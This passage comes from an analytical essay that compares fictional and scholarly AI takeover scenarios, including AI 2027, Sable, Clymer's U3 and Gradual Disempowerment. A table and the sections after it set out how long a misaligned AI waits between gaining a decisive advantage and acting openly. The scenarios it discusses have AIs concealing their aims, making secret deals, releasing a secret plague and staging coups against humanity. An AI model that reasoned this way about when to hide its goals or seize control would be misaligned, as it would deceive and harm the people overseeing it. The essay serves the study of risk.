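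In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI scheming or anyone planning it. Governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well, they argue, partly because these institutions depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions have less reason to look after people. The changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that rely on AI can use their wealth to lobby for rules that favour more automation, and a government that no longer needs workers' taxes has less reason to refuse.

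Even in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, only a tiny circle of people controls the AIs, and everyone else depends on their goodwill. In the 2029 chapter, people begin to see that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies. The scenario compares this to a poor country sitting on giant oil fields.

Gradual disempowerment involves no strike, but one can still ask how much time passes between the point of no return and the moment people notice they have lost control. However, there is no decisive advantage to count from, and no AI whose restraint needs explaining. If the race ending of AI 2027 stopped in late 2029, it would look much like gradual disempowerment from the outside, with people rich, comfortable and obsolete, and their institutions captured. The lack of an attack would then mean only that no AI wanted to attack, and people would still have lost control.

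### The stories side by side

| Story | When the AI gains its advantage | When it openly acts | Interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2029, when Consensus-1 replaces both AIs | Mid-2030 | About a year | More power makes success more certain |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Probably early 2029, when most chips are new; the secret deal is in July 2028 | Around 2030 | About one to two years | None given |
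| AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario | Never | It acts within weeks of November 2027 | No wait | An aligned rival is improving faster |
| Sable | About three years after it leaves the laboratory | Soon afterwards, but the secret plague comes more than two years earlier | Probably a few weeks | It has nothing left to gain, and galaxies are receding |
| Clymer's U3 | March 2026 or some months later | By about early 2027 | At most about 11 months | It spreads and gathers hardware first |
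| Gwern's story | During a hard takeoff | The story has no calendar dates | Too short for a long build-up | Its abilities grow too fast for people to react |
| Bostrom's phases | At the end of the secret preparation | At once | None, by definition | It no longer needs secrecy |
| Christiano's two failures | No single AI gains one | Never in the first; a crisis sets the date in the second | Doesn't apply | No AI plans an attack |
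| Kulveit and colleagues | No single AI gains one | Never | Doesn't apply | People lose influence gradually |

### What makes a wait long or short

The AIs that wait longest have dealt with their rivals first. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences agree on a common successor before anyone makes an open move. An AI hurries when it has a rival that it can't absorb, infiltrate or buy off. Sable can't bargain with the military laboratories or break into them, so it attacks while it still depends on people. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 acts at even worse odds for a similar reason. U3 stays patient despite having competitors four and seven months behind it, because they mainly keep OpenEye from slowing down.

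*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a page on the book's website, explains why Sable has no equal. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is realistic, since the Go-playing AI AlphaGo and ChatGPT both had almost no equals when they came out. It also made the story easier to write, because several equal AIs would have required distracting detail about the politics among them. They don't think it matters much for the later stages whether one AI or a group carries out the plan. They may be right about who wins, but the number of AIs probably does affect the timing. The two superintelligences in *AI 2027* spend about a year on an arms race and a treaty that Sable never needs.

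The need for human labour lengthens an AI's wait only if the AI can neither replace people nor keep just the ones it needs. Agent-5 depends on human builders and suppliers for much of 2028 and leaves everyone alive. Sable also needs people, but it lets many of them die while robots take over their jobs. In the slowdown ending, labour can't explain the delay, because the coup is bloodless and the Chinese workforce survives it.

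New technology has a more direct effect, because it determines how quickly an AI can improve its odds. Sable's molecular factories may double every hour, so they could grow a thousandfold in ten hours. The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in a little under a year at the end of 2028, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take most of a decade. An AI that waits until extra strength no longer helps much would therefore wait days with Sable's factories and years with the robot economy. Yampolskiy's AI might wait for decades, which would fit only a world where growth is slower than in either story.

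The technology in Sable's last chapter is so fast partly because Yudkowsky and Soares based it on their best guess at the limits of what is physically possible. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say that nobody can easily predict which exact technologies a superintelligence would develop, but that it would probably get close to those limits. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from existing industry, such as car factories that could switch to making robots. Much of the difference between a few weeks and a year comes from these different starting points.

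Writers also set the pace to suit their readers. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the first night almost straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so, which is part of why the story includes three years of plague and robots.

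The video channel AI in Context had to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes, so it simplified or cut several parts, including the book's repeated waves of disease. Clymer admits partway through his story that, as a 22-year-old programmer who hadn't studied biology seriously since school, he found it hard to plan a war for a superintelligence. He says his guesses about the ending are "probably wildly off".

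None of these writers offers the length of the wait as a firm prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a story made entirely of plausible choices can still be very unlikely as a whole. If a plot depends on ten independent choices, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. They compare the outcome to a game against a far stronger chess program. You can be confident that you will lose without knowing which moves it will make or how many it will need.

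Even if the stories agreed on the timing, that would mean little, because their writers share many ideas and talk to each other. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his story. The same organisation produced *AI 2027* and the 2026 scenario. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the text of *AI 2027*, also reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and described its Sable story as just an example of how disaster might happen.
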